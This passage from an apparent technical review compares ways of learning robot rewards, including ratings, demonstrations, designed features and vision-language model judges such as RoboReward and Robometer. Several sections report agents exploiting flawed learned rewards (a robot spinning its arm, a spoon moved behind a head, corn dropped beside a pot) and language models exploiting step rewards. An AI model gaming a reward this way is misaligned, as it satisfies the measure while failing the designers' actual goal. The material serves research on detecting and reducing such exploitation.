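The curves measured how close the agent was to an apple, so the best policy would have been to stand next to one without eating it. Rahtz and colleagues therefore supplemented the reward model with a written rule. It added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then dropped to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it does when an apple disappears. An agent that approached an apple and quickly looked away might also trigger the bonus, although 15 steps last only about a quarter of a second.

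The agent's planning method may also have limited how much it exploited errors in the reward model. It compared 128 random plans, carried out the first half of the best one and then planned again. If only one random plan in 10,000 reaches a particular false positive, that false positive will appear in about 1.3% of these comparisons. An agent that trains for millions of steps could learn to reach it every time. The result therefore doesn't show that the reward model would withstand a stronger optimiser.

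### Whether IRL and written rewards hold up better

Inverse reinforcement learning has some built-in protection against such exploitation because it repeatedly compares the agent's behaviour with the expert's. In Abbeel and Ng's method, a car that exploited the learned weights would have different feature counts from the expert's, and the next round would change the weights. This works only if the features capture the difference; if none of them distinguishes the hard shoulder from lane 1, the comparison won't detect that a car is driving on the shoulder.

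The protection also weakens if the designer freezes the learned reward and trains a new agent on it. In the last rounds of adversarial IRL, the first agent behaves almost like the expert, so the classifier trains on few bad states and may stop classifying them as bad. A new agent, which starts out moving at random, will soon visit them. Drawing failure examples from all stored experience, as Singh and colleagues do, should reduce this problem, but the examples still cover only states that earlier agents visited.

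Some direct evidence comes from training new agents on learned rewards. In the AIRL experiment with a disabled four-legged robot, a new agent trained on the learned reward scored less than half as much as one trained on the true reward. However, the experiment also changed the robot's body, so it can't separate the effect of that change from the effect of training a new agent. *Supervised Reward Inference* also trained new agents on rewards inferred from behaviour, and these agents came much closer to the results achieved with the true reward when the training labels covered the places they could reach.

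A written reward uses no training data, so it can't be affected by gaps in that data. Where its inputs are reliable, it can work as well as a classifier. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier software package for training robots, used a written reward for inserting a component into a circuit board and classifiers for routing a cable and moving an object between bins. With the help of 20 demonstrations per task, the robot succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials on each. The written reward checked the gripper's position, on the assumption that the gripper held the component firmly. If the component slipped out, the robot could earn the reward with an empty gripper.

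Written rewards can therefore have false positives too, as in 2026, when hopping backwards scored well on walking rewards. But an engineer can read a written rule and may spot the assumption about the gripper before training. A neural network's false positives are much harder to find by inspection, so someone has to search for them with queries or by watching trained agents.

Exploitation has remained a problem with newer models. RoboReward's results suggest that more accurate reward models help, but Cheng and colleagues and DeepSeek's researchers both reported in 2025 that language models exploited learned rewards for individual steps. DeepSeek's solution was to reward final answers that a program can check. This doesn't work for a task such as draping a cloth neatly, because a program can't judge neatness from a camera image unless someone has first taught it what counts as neat.

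## Raw observations or expert-designed features

A camera image shows the wrinkles in a cloth, but a list of the robot's joint positions doesn't. A reward model that receives only joint positions can't learn to score a smooth cloth higher than a wrinkled one, however many labels it is trained on. Learning a reward from labels or demonstrations therefore requires choosing the model's input. Ziebart and colleagues' IRL model of taxi routes used 22 designed features, while Hilleli and El-Yaniv trained their reward network on pixels.

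### Two thresholds or 165,888 numbers

Suppose the four-lane road is 14 metres wide and the car has a sensor that measures its distance from the left edge. Lane 3 runs from 7 to 10.5 metres, so the reward function needs only this measurement and two thresholds. A person can teach the thresholds with 14 labels. If the first marks a frame at 8.75 metres as good, the left threshold must lie between 0 and 8.75 metres. Labelling a frame in the middle of the remaining range halves it, so seven more labels narrow it to less than 10 cm. Another six do the same for the right threshold. An engineer can then read the two numbers and immediately see if either is off by a metre.

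Hilleli and El-Yaniv's network received 165,888 numbers per decision and trained on about 30,000 labelled frames. Even a linear model, with one weight per number, would have more than five weights for every label. Many sets of weights would fit all the labels, and most of them would rely mainly on something other than the lanes.

The count of 14 labels leaves out the work of building the sensor, though. Someone had to decide that the distance from the left edge mattered and find a way to measure it in rain and on bends. If the passenger also cares about cyclists, the engineer has to add another measurement. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) argue in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* that for most real tasks nobody can list every relevant feature in advance. A model that takes in pixels doesn't need such a list. It can in principle learn about anything the camera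 records, and the designer can switch to a new task by changing the labels.

### Rating grasps by their fingertip forces

The case for features is strongest in tasks where a few measurements contain nearly everything that matters. In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) taught a five-fingered robot hand to pick up a small box without a camera. Engineers have devised many formulas for grasp stability, but robots grasp better when they learn from a person who guides the hand. In this study, a person instead rated some of the robot's attempts from −1,000 to 1,000. The reward model's inputs were the strengths of the fingertip forces, which the robot calculated from its joint torques.

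Daniel and colleagues chose ratings because a comparison between two attempts provides only one bit of information. Psychological experiments suggest that people can convey 1.6 to 3.9 bits when they judge a simple quantity, enough to distinguish about 3 to 15 levels. Ratings on a 2,000-point scale will therefore be noisy, and the reward model has to allow for that.

They used a Gaussian process, a method that predicts the rating of a new grasp from the ratings of similar ones and also estimates how uncertain the prediction is. Let $o$ be the list of fingertip forces in a grasp. The similarity of two grasps is

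$$k(o,o') = a^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert o-o'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $a$ sets how widely the ratings vary and $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The list $R$ contains the ratings so far. The matrix $K$ contains the similarities between the rated grasps, with the variance of the person's rating noise, $\beta$, added along its diagonal. The list $k$ contains the similarities between the new grasp and the rated ones. The predicted rating and its variance are then

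$$\mu(o) = k^{\top}K^{-1}R, \qquad \sigma^2(o) = k(o,o) - k^{\top}K^{-1}k.$$

The prediction is a weighted sum of the existing ratings. Its variance is $a^2$ for a grasp unlike any the person has rated and shrinks as the person rates similar grasps.

As an example, suppose the person has rated a single grasp, at 800, with $a = 500$ and a noise level $\sqrt{\beta}$ of 50. The formulas give the following predictions for other grasps:

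| Distance from the rated grasp | Predicted rating $\mu$ | Uncertainty $\sigma$ | $\sigma/\sqrt{\beta}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 792 | 50 | 1.0 |
| $0.25\,\ell$ | 768 | 132 | 2.6 |
| $\ell$ | 480 | 399 | 8.0 |
| $3\,\ell$ | 9 | 500 | 10.0 |

The last column determines when the algorithm requests a rating. After each batch of 15 grasps, the algorithm picks the grasp most likely to beat the best one rated so far. It requests a rating only if the person hasn't rated that grasp yet and $\sigma/\sqrt{\beta}$ exceeds a threshold $\lambda$, which was 3 in the grasping experiment. In the example, it could request a rating for a grasp at a distance of $\ell$, but not for one at $0.25\,\ell$, where its uncertainty is not much larger than the noise in the person's ratings. The robot repeats the chosen grasp so that the person can rate it, the model updates, and the algorithm looks for another candidate.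 When the best candidate fails either test, the robot goes back to practising, with the predicted ratings as its reward.

The threshold has to suit the task. In a simulated reaching task, raising $\lambda$ from 1.3 to 1.5 roughly halved the number of ratings but moderately reduced performance, and performance was already getting worse at $\lambda = 2$.

In the real experiment, the box contained 350 grams of metal bars, so it would slip from a weak grip. The robot made 150 attempts in each of three trials, and in every trial it learned to lift the box and keep it in its original orientation. This took 6 ratings in the first trial, 12 in the second and 27 in the third. The third trial took more because a thumb joint failed after about 80 attempts and the robot had to find another way to hold the box. The new grip produced forces unlike any the person had rated, which triggered more requests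 for ratings.

For comparison, Daniel and colleagues wrote a reward by hand that used the same forces and aimed for a certain total across the fingers. The robot learned to lift the box reliably in two trials and lifted it in 10 of the last 15 attempts in the third, but it didn't keep the box in its original orientation. An even grip and one in which two fingers apply most of the force can produce the same total. The researchers call this reward naive, and a more elaborate formula might have done better, but they note that orientation is hard to describe using only forces.

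The learned reward had no measurement of orientation either, so it must have learned which patterns of force tend to go with a box held the right way. The same patterns also seem to have worked for a wooden pestle, which the robot learned to grasp reliably in a single trial using only the ratings from the first box trial. This transfer isn't surprising, because the pestle was similar in size to the box, and forces contain no information about an object's colour and little about its shape. With a much heavier or more lopsided object, the same pattern of force might no longer go with the right orientation.

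Another simulated experiment shows the advantage of using fewer inputs. A five-jointed arm had 100 control parameters. After 50 ratings, the arm performed significantly better with a reward model based on its five joint angles than with a method that predicted ratings directly from the 100 parameters. The two methods also chose movements differently, so the inputs may not explain the whole gap.

The journal version, *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* by Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, added a task in which a robot had to swing a pendulum upright. Two features described each attempt, the tip's distance from the upright position and the pendulum's energy, both summed over the attempt. The energy helps to identify attempts that first swing the other way to gather momentum. The right amount of energy is hard to specify in advance, but the robot learned the task with about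 eight ratings on average. The algorithm here requested a rating only if the answer was likely to change the policy, and in simulation this rule needed fewer than half as many ratings as the earlier one.

The raters in the real-robot experiments were the researchers themselves. They knew which features the model used, and other people might have needed more ratings.

### Ratings against demonstrations

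Daniel and colleagues also compared their method with maximum entropy IRL on a simulated task in which a movement had to pass through one or two given points. The IRL demonstrations were slightly imperfect, missing the points by up to 0.1 units. The table gives the average score of the best policy after 5, 10 and 20 interactions, where an interaction is one rating or one demonstration.

| Task | Method | 5 interactions | 10 interactions | 20 interactions |
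|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point | Ratings | 995.2 | 999.2 | 999.2 |
| One point | IRL | 983 | 977.3 | 984 |
| Two points | Ratings | 970.7 | 998 | 999.1 |
| Two points | IRL | 994.1 | 996 | 996 |

IRL did better than the ratings method only with two points and five interactions. It probably had the advantage there because a demonstration shows a route past both points, while a rating is one number for the whole movement. With ten or more interactions, the ratings method did slightly better, perhaps because IRL reproduced small errors in the demonstrations. Counting a rating and a demonstration as one interaction each also favours IRL, since a demonstration usually takes more effort.

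### A gripper in the right place and a cloth that isn't

On the cloth-draping task, Singh and colleagues also tested a hand-designed reward based on the gripper's distance from its target position. The robot learned to move the gripper straight to the target, which failed because no straight path there drapes the cloth over the box. The robot solved the task with every reward learned from images except the fixed classifier's.

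The comparison changed the robot's input as well as its reward. The robot trained on the written reward received only the gripper's position, so it couldn't have adjusted to the cloth. But a camera probably wouldn't have helped, because the robot collects more reward the sooner the gripper reaches its goal, which makes a straight line the best policy whatever the robot can see. A designer could reward a path that goes up and over the box, but would first have to find one that works, and a thinner cloth might still crumple on the same path.

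### Rewards that the features cannot express

A reward computed from features gives the same value to any two states with the same features. For example, a model that receives only the gripper's position scores a smooth cloth and a crumpled one equally when the gripper is in the same place.

Even with the right features, the formula that combines them may be too simple. Suppose the only feature on the four-lane road is the lane number $x$, and the reward is $wx$. The best lane is 4 if $w$ is positive and 1 if it is negative, so no weight makes lane 3 the best. Adding $x^2$ as a second feature fixes this. For example, the reward $6x - x^2$ gives 5, 8, 9 and 8 for lanes 1 to 4.

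*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) describes the same limit with a robot that played a kind of mini-golf. Ten people each privately scored eight targets, then answered questions about which of two shots they preferred. The features were the shot's speed and angle. A linear reward can favour only the extremes of these features, so it can never rank a middle target best, but a Gaussian process with the same features can.

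After 15 questions chosen to be informative, the Gaussian process predicted 74% of people's answers to new questions, compared with 62% for the linear reward. People rated its best shot 6.9 out of 9 on average, compared with 3.4 for the linear reward's best shot. The accuracy figures come from only five test questions per person, but the difference in shot quality is large. A more flexible formula can't make up for a missing input, though. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to design the features, since a raw trajectory has far too many dimensions for their method.

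### Cues that happen to fit the labels

A reward model trained on pixels has the opposite problem, because its input contains a lot of irrelevant detail. Suppose an instructor happens to stay in lane 3 next to the track's grandstand and leaves it everywhere else. A network that detects the grandstand will fit the labels as well as one that detects the lane, and will be just as accurate on held-out frames from the same drive. But an agent trained on this reward could learn to stop by the grandstand, regardless of which lane it is in.

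Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured how much harm such errors can do. They trained reward networks on 52,326 pairwise comparisons of trajectories in three simulated tasks. A program used the true reward to make the comparisons. They then trained one agent on each learned reward and another on the true reward.

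| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with a robot arm | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The agents did very well by the learned rewards, so poor training doesn't explain the failures. In the feeding task, the average learned reward was 277 for the agent trained on it and only 124 for the agent trained on the true reward.

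The feeding robot tended to move the spoon behind the person's head. Nearly all the trajectories in the training data had approached the mouth from the front, and a simplified example shows why that matters. Let $x$ be the distance in centimetres from the spoon to the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. A sensible reward is $-|x|$, which is highest at the mouth. In front of the face, $-x$ gives the same values, so training data from there fits both formulas equally well. But 20 cm behind the mouth, $-|x|$ gives −20, while $-x$ gives +20, which is higher than the 0 it gives at the mouth.

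In the reaching task, irrelevant inputs caused part of the problem. The true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the effort of moving, but the network also received the angles and speeds of the joints. The reward it learned rose with the speed of one joint, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. The more of these inputs Tien and colleagues left in, the worse the robot did. Removing them all greatly improved the robot's performance but raised the network's held-out accuracy only slightly, so accuracy was a poor indicator of the problem.

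All of these networks received measurements such as positions and speeds, not pixels, so designed features help when they are chosen well but don't guarantee protection from misleading cues. In the feeding task, a designer could have ruled out the mistake with $-x$ by supplying the absolute distance. The problem is probably worse with pixels, because an image contains many more possible cues than a list of measurements, but this experiment didn't test that.

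Even with a correct reward, the agent's policy can also learn to rely on a misleading cue. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right. Agents can learn to run right instead of going for the coin, and designers won't notice until someone moves the coin.

### Teaching one feature at a time

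If experts can't think of every useful feature, users can teach the missing ones. In Bobu and colleagues' method, a person teaches a feature by moving the robot. To teach it to keep a cup of coffee away from a laptop, they place the arm above the laptop and move it away until the distance seems safe. The recorded movement is called a feature trace. The person doesn't have to give any state a number, because the method assumes only that the feature, here closeness to the laptop, decreases along the trace.

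Every pair of states in a trace is then a training example. A neural network takes in a state and outputs the feature's value. Training treats each pair as a comparison in which the earlier state scores higher, and uses the same formula that converts people's comparisons into rewards.

The traces in the experiments averaged 31 states. A trace of that length contains $31 \times 30/2 = 465$ pairs of states, so ten traces give 4,650. Another term in the loss makes all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low one. Once the robot has its features, maximum entropy IRL only has to learn a weight for each, which takes a few demonstrations.

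On a real robot arm, four traces from an expert were enough to teach simple features, such as the height above the table or the distance from the laptop. A feature that penalised moving above or between two objects needed more traces. Bobu and colleagues then compared rewards built from taught features with deep IRL, which trains a neural network on demonstrations to predict the reward directly from the state. For rewards that combined three features, their method used up to 30 traces and three demonstrations, while deep IRL used up to 30 demonstrations. The taught features led to more accurate rewards and better behaviour. With a single simple feature, both methods led to equally good behaviour.

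Beginners taught features less well than experts, but their features were still useful. In an online study, 12 people with technical backgrounds taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. When the robot lacked only one feature, learning it from a beginner led to a more accurate reward than deep IRL. When all the features came from beginners, the advantage was no longer reliable, perhaps because the errors in several features add up. The beginners were at a disadvantage in this comparison, since deep IRL had an expert's demonstrations on the real robot.

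The method can also detect when a feature is missing. Suppose a person pushes the arm away from the laptop. The robot calculates the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. If the person pushed much harder than that, they were probably correcting something the features don't measure, so the robot prompts them for traces of a new feature.

Taught features still need a fairly compact input. The networks received 27 numbers for the positions of the joints and objects, and Bobu and colleagues assumed that the robot knew where the objects were. When they added the nine numbers that describe the hand's orientation, the networks learned misleading correlations, so the researchers trained each feature on positions or orientation alone. They leave camera images to future work and note that someone may not know how to give a trace for an abstract quality such as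 comfort.

### Pretrained representations

A network already trained on other data can supply the features instead. It might represent an image as 512 numbers. If the designer freezes the network and fits one weight to each number, the labels have to determine 512 weights instead of 165,888. Nobody has to name the features, and the designer still needs no sensor other than a camera.

This works only if the representation preserves what the task depends on. Hilleli and El-Yaniv's reward network, for example, started from the parameters of their imitation network, which probably hadn't learned to distinguish lanes well because the driver it imitated had ignored them. This may partly explain why a fifth of the labels gave an accuracy of only 66%. Hilleli and El-Yaniv didn't test a reward network that started from random parameters, so it isn't clear how much the imitation network's parameters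 helped.

A representation can therefore have both of the problems described above. A network trained to classify objects may produce almost the same numbers for a memory card that is fully in its slot and one that is a millimetre short. A reward model built on those numbers can't distinguish success from failure, however many labels it gets. The same representation may preserve the difference between morning and afternoon light, which would be a misleading cue if all the successes were recorded in the morning. Training the whole network on the new labels can restore some of the lost detail, but it again requires more labels.

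Recent results suggest that pretraining makes designed features less necessary, at least for robot arms. In the 2026 *RoboReward* experiments, progress scores from a pretrained vision-language model worked almost as well as the true success signal in simulation, but AI judges still did worse than a human judge on a real arm.

These results don't show whether a few good measurements would have needed fewer labels than a pretrained network on the same task. But a designer can check a representation before collecting many labels. For the memory card, the designer can photograph it fully inserted and a millimetre short under the same light, then fully inserted under a different light. If the representation's values change more with the light than with the card's position, the designer should move the camera closer or measure the position directly.

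## How much human work each approach needs, and whether models can do the labelling

Daniel and colleagues' robot hand learned to lift a box using as few as 6 ratings, while Hilleli and El-Yaniv's instructor labelled about 30,000 frames for one driving task. The table lists the human input per task in nine studies.

| Study and task | Human input | Time and other work |
|---|---|---|
| Hilleli and El-Yaniv: keep to a lane | About 30,000 labelled frames | About an hour of driving, plus two hours of demonstrations |
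| Luo and colleagues: robot assembly | About 1,200 labelled frames, 20 to 30 demonstrations | Corrections throughout training |
| Singh and colleagues: mug, cloth and book | 80 success images, 25 to 75 queries | 1.5 to 4 hours of robot practice |
| Daniel and colleagues: lift a box | 6 to 27 ratings | 150 robot attempts |
| Rahtz and colleagues: collect apples | 700 reward curves | Recordings of careful exploration |
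| Bobu and colleagues: move an arm safely | Up to 30 feature traces, 3 demonstrations | – |
| Abbeel and Ng: copy a driving style | One demonstration | 2 minutes of driving, then a choice among the learned policies |
| Ziebart and colleagues: predict taxi routes | Recordings of 25 drivers | 12 weeks of ordinary work |
| Booth and colleagues: Hungry Thirsty | A written reward | Up to an hour of design |

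These figures don't show which approach needs the least human work, because they are in different units. At ten frames per second, 30,000 frames are 50 minutes of driving, and the instructor only had to react when the car entered or left the correct lane. If that happened every ten seconds, the instructor made about 300 decisions to produce the 30,000 labels. The time a person spends answering can also be much shorter than the time they have to be available. Singh and colleagues' system made 50 queries in four hours on the cloth task. At five seconds each, the answers would take about four minutes, but someone had to be available for the full four hours.

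The work also varies in difficulty and in the skill it requires. The people who rated grasps were researchers who knew what the reward model measured, whereas almost anyone can tell whether a mug is on a coaster. Participants could write a reward for a toy task like Hungry Thirsty in an hour, but about half of them got it wrong. The taxi drivers were experts, but they produced their data while doing their jobs, and the resulting model covered a whole city. Singh and colleagues needed new success images for every task.

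A fair comparison would have the same people label states and give demonstrations for the same task, and would record their time and mistakes. None of the nine studies did this. Daniel and colleagues' simulated comparison of ratings with demonstrations came closest, but it counted interactions instead of measuring time.

Most of this work also has to be repeated for every new task. Since 2025, several groups have tried to avoid this by training a vision-language model on robot videos from many tasks. Given a written instruction and a video, the model can evaluate performance on a task for which nobody has collected labels.

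### Making failures out of successes

Training such a judge requires examples of failure, but most public robot videos show successful demonstrations. *RoboReward*, released in January 2026, draws on two collections. Open X-Embodiment combines about a million demonstrations from many laboratories, and the researchers used at most 1,200 from each of its datasets. RoboArena contains attempts by robot policies, many of them unsuccessful, which human evaluators scored from 0 to 100. The researchers converted these scores to a five-level scale, from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (a perfect result), and gave every Open X-Embodiment demonstration a 5.

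They then turned successes into failures in two ways. The first was to pair the video with a different instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot shows partial progress on "put the pepper on the shelf" and no progress on "clean the pot". The second was to end the video before the robot had finished, leaving the instruction unchanged.

Language models did most of the labelling. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini described each video and planned instructions for which the video would deserve scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. A smaller model, Qwen3, wrote the instructions, and GPT-5 mini checked the results and rejected inconsistent sets. This process is too slow to run while a robot is learning, so the researchers used its output to train two faster scoring models, RoboReward 4B and RoboReward 8B, which have 4 and 8 billion parameters.

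The training set has 45,072 examples, each consisting of a video, an instruction and a score. Only 7,337 of them, about 16%, come from RoboArena, where people gave the scores. RoboArena is also the main source of real failures, such as a gripper slipping off a handle. Examples made by swapping the instruction or cutting the video short are not good substitutes, because the first kind shows a robot doing the wrong task well and the second shows a robot that has done nothing wrong so far.

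Training on the artificial failures still greatly reduced the error on the researchers' test. Removing them raised the 4B model's average error from 0.845 to 1.450 levels, and removing only the cut videos raised it to 1.075. But the error on test videos from RoboArena was about 0.8 in all three cases. The rest of the test set contains failures made in the same artificial ways, so some of the improvement may come from training on similar examples.

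### Twenty-two models on the same test

The test set, RoboRewardBench, has 2,831 examples, with task descriptions that don't appear in the training set. One person checked each example, and the researchers discarded those where the video didn't justify the score. Models are evaluated by the average distance between their scores and the correct ones, on a scale of 1 to 5. If all five scores were equally common, random guessing would give an average error of 1.6, and always answering 3 would give 1.2.

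The researchers compared 22 models, including their own two. The table shows eight of them.

| Rank | Model | Error on the whole test | Error on RoboArena videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| 4 | RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| 7 | Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
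| 11 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| 22 | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

The RoboArena column is the better guide to how closely each model agrees with people, because GPT-5 mini helped label the other videos. The person who checked the test set also saw GPT-5 mini's reasons for accepting each score, which may have influenced their verdict. GPT-5 mini ranks second on the whole test but only fifth on RoboArena. RoboReward 8B, which is Qwen3-VL 8B trained further on the new data, ranks first on both, but it improves on Qwen3-VL 8B by 0.227 levels overall and by only 0.079 on RoboArena. The overall figure weights 23 groups of videos equally, so RoboArena's 1,000 videos have little influence on it.

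RoboReward 8B's accuracy also varies widely from one set of tasks to another. Its error was 0.100 on one set of pick-and-place tasks, but 1.394 on videos of two arms reaching for and unfolding towels. On a set of household tasks such as laying a table and making coffee, its error was 1.200, compared with 0.100 for Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model. The competing models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

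### Whether a more accurate judge trains a better robot

The researchers found a correlation of 0.83 between a judge's accuracy and the resulting policy's success in simulation by comparing versions of one judge saved at different stages of training, along with the model it started from. This is good evidence that accuracy matters, but versions of a single model probably make similar mistakes. Average error can be less informative when the judges are very different. For example, if one judge is wrong by a single level on 500 of 1,000 attempts, and another gives a 5 to 125 attempts that deserve a 1, both have an average error of 0.5, but a robot could learn to exploit the second judge much more easily.

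The researchers also trained a real robot arm on two tasks it hadn't seen before. At the end of each attempt, either a person gave a reward of 1 or 0, or one of two models scored the attempt from 1 to 5. One of the models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 from Google DeepMind, had already received special training in judging robot tasks. The table gives success rates over 20 test attempts.

| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
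|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

With only 20 attempts, the differences between RoboReward 8B and the person could be due to chance, but the difference between 50% and 10% on the monkey task is probably not. Some of Gemini's mistakes would be obvious to anyone watching. Gemini gave a 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and a 2 to one that opened it. When the researchers prompted it to describe the failed attempt, it generated a description in which the gripper closed around the handle and pulled.

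Training lasted 6,000 steps per task, with at most 70 steps per attempt, so the person had to judge at least 86 attempts. Judging them is much less work than labelling thousands of frames, and may be less work than putting the monkey back after each attempt, which somebody usually has to do whether a person or a model gives the reward. An automatic judge therefore saves the most time when the robot can reset the scene itself or when many robots practise at once.

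### Comparisons between good and bad attempts

A failed attempt is hard to score frame by frame, because the robot may get close to the goal, drop the object and start again. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, avoid the problem by training their judge to compare attempts. Their dataset has more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people. For successful demonstrations, the judge learns to predict progress from the position of each frame, so a frame halfway through gets 0.5. It also learns to pick the better of two videos. The training pairs come from three sources:

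- a successful and a less successful attempt at the same task;
- videos of two different tasks, only one of which matches the instruction;
- a demonstration and a version of it that runs partly backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work.

Nobody has to score the failures for this. People still provided most of the recordings by operating robots, and the dataset includes RoboArena's human scores and *RoboReward*'s training set. Operators often keep recording for some time after the task is done, so the researchers looked at ten recordings from each source and marked where the task ended, which took at most two minutes per source. They list end points for 36 sources, so the marking took little more than an hour in total, and the resulting dataset can serve many tasks.

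The researchers measured how well each judge ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in newly recorded videos that none of the judges had seen in training. The scale runs from −1 to 1, and without ties a score of 0.5 means that 75% of pairs are in the right order. Robometer scored 0.64 and RoboReward 4B scored 0.50. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer only on *RoboReward*'s data, it scored 0.55, so both the training method and the larger dataset probably helped. A version that learned progress without comparisons scored 0.31.

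A real robot arm then learned two tasks with each judge. The first was to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table. In about 40 minutes, the success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward 4B. The second was to put a toy corn cob in a pot and then put the lid on. Success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward 4B. RoboReward often counted corn that had landed beside the pot as correctly placed, and the robot learned to drop the corn in various parts of the rack.

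False positives explain much of the difference. During training on the bowl task, RoboReward 4B reported success 51 times and was wrong 45 of those times, often because the robot had moved some other object. Robometer reported success 18 times and was always right. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RoboReward, which was trained to score finished attempts. The researchers also used it to decide when an attempt was finished, which gave it many more chances to be wrong. They also used the smaller of the two RoboReward models, although the larger one had done no better on their ranking test.

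Robometer has weaknesses. In a failure-detection test on seven tasks, it did worst on folding a towel, where it only equalled a simple method based on the robot policy's own uncertainty. RoboReward 4B did slightly better than Robometer on stirring a pot. Robometer processes eight frames of a video, so it can miss an important event in a long task, and it can't detect a weak grip until the object slips. It also needs detailed instructions for long tasks. On "make coffee", its progress score stalled or fell when the instruction was brief but rose steadily when the instruction listed the steps.

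### Labels from the order of the frames

*Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses no human scores. It takes 11 evenly spaced frames from each recording and labels them 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The recordings come from 24 datasets of robots, people handling objects and simulated tasks. The method still relies on the people who performed the tasks, and on the questionable assumption that later frames always show more progress.

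Three separate judges were trained on these labels: one scores progress, one decides whether the task is complete, and one picks which of two frames is closer to the goal. The completion judge was right 69.38% of the time, compared with 69.23% for the same model before training, so the labels hardly helped it judge completion.

The progress judge chose the right level for 13.87% of frames, barely more than the untrained model's 13.10%. Its average error was 0.302 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the test frames were spread evenly over the eleven levels, always answering 0.5 would give a lower error, about 0.27, though a constant score would be useless as a reward. The judge was much better at telling success from failure. On simulated attempts by the starting policy, it scored 0.874 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

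Wu and colleagues then used several judges to train a policy on simulated manipulation tasks. The policy started with a success rate of 55.6%. Further training raised this to 58.9% with their progress judge and 57.4% with Robometer, but lowered it to 53.4% with RoboReward 8B. Even the simulator's true reward raised it only to 60.7%, so the judges had little room to differ. The researchers trained one policy per reward, and differences of a few points could easily change in another run. They also queried every judge once per ten steps, again a use for which RoboReward wasn't designed. Still, the result is a reason not to choose a judge by its rank on RoboRewardBench alone.

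In their experiments on real robots, they instead recorded 60 attempts at each task by the starting policy, used progress scores to pick out the better ones, and trained the policy to imitate those. The table gives success rates over 60 test attempts.

| Task | Starting policy | Scores from the untrained model | Scores from the trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38.3% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
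| Stack a can on a cube | 43.3% | 31.7% | 55.0% |
| Open a drawer | 46.7% | 18.3% | 61.7% |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 8.3% | 95.0% | 88.3% |

The trained judge improved the policy on all four tasks, whereas the untrained model made it worse on two. On the tissue task, the untrained model did slightly better than the trained one. Even after training, 45% of attempts to stack the can failed. The experiment did not compare the models with a human judge. At ten seconds per attempt, a person could have scored all 60 in ten minutes, perhaps with better results.

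### Whether people still need to label each task

The three projects provide fairly strong evidence that labelling each task separately is becoming unnecessary. In 2019, Singh and colleagues needed 80 success images and dozens of answered queries to teach a robot one task. In 2026, robots improved substantially on new tasks without any task-specific labels. The number of human scores needed per task also falls as a judge is reused. If *RoboReward*'s judge served 100 tasks, its 7,337 training scores from RoboArena would come to about 73 per task, roughly the number of queries Singh and colleagues needed for the book task. With 10,000 tasks, there would be less than one score per task.

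A more cautious reading is that people still do the labelling, but at other stages. Before training, they perform hundreds of thousands of demonstrations, score attempts for RoboArena and mark where recordings should end. Afterwards, they check test sets and whether the robot has really learned the task. More labels also still help. After Liang and colleagues trained Robometer further on about 11,000 robot successes, failures and corrections, its ranking score on that kind of data rose from 0.436 to 0.802. Only one of these robot trials included a human judge, and that person's rewards produced the best policies on both tasks.

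The cautious reading fits the evidence better, but people don't have to go back to labelling thousands of frames per task. For a short task whose result is visible to a camera, a designer can reasonably start with an existing judge and use human labels to check it. If a person reviews 60 randomly chosen attempts that the judge accepted and finds no failures, the true share of failures among accepted attempts is below about 5%, with 95% confidence. The review might take ten minutes, but the designer should repeat it as the policy changes, because a robot that has learned to exploit the judge will produce different attempts. For towels, long tasks and anything that depends on force, the designer should expect the check to find mistakes and allow time to collect new labels.
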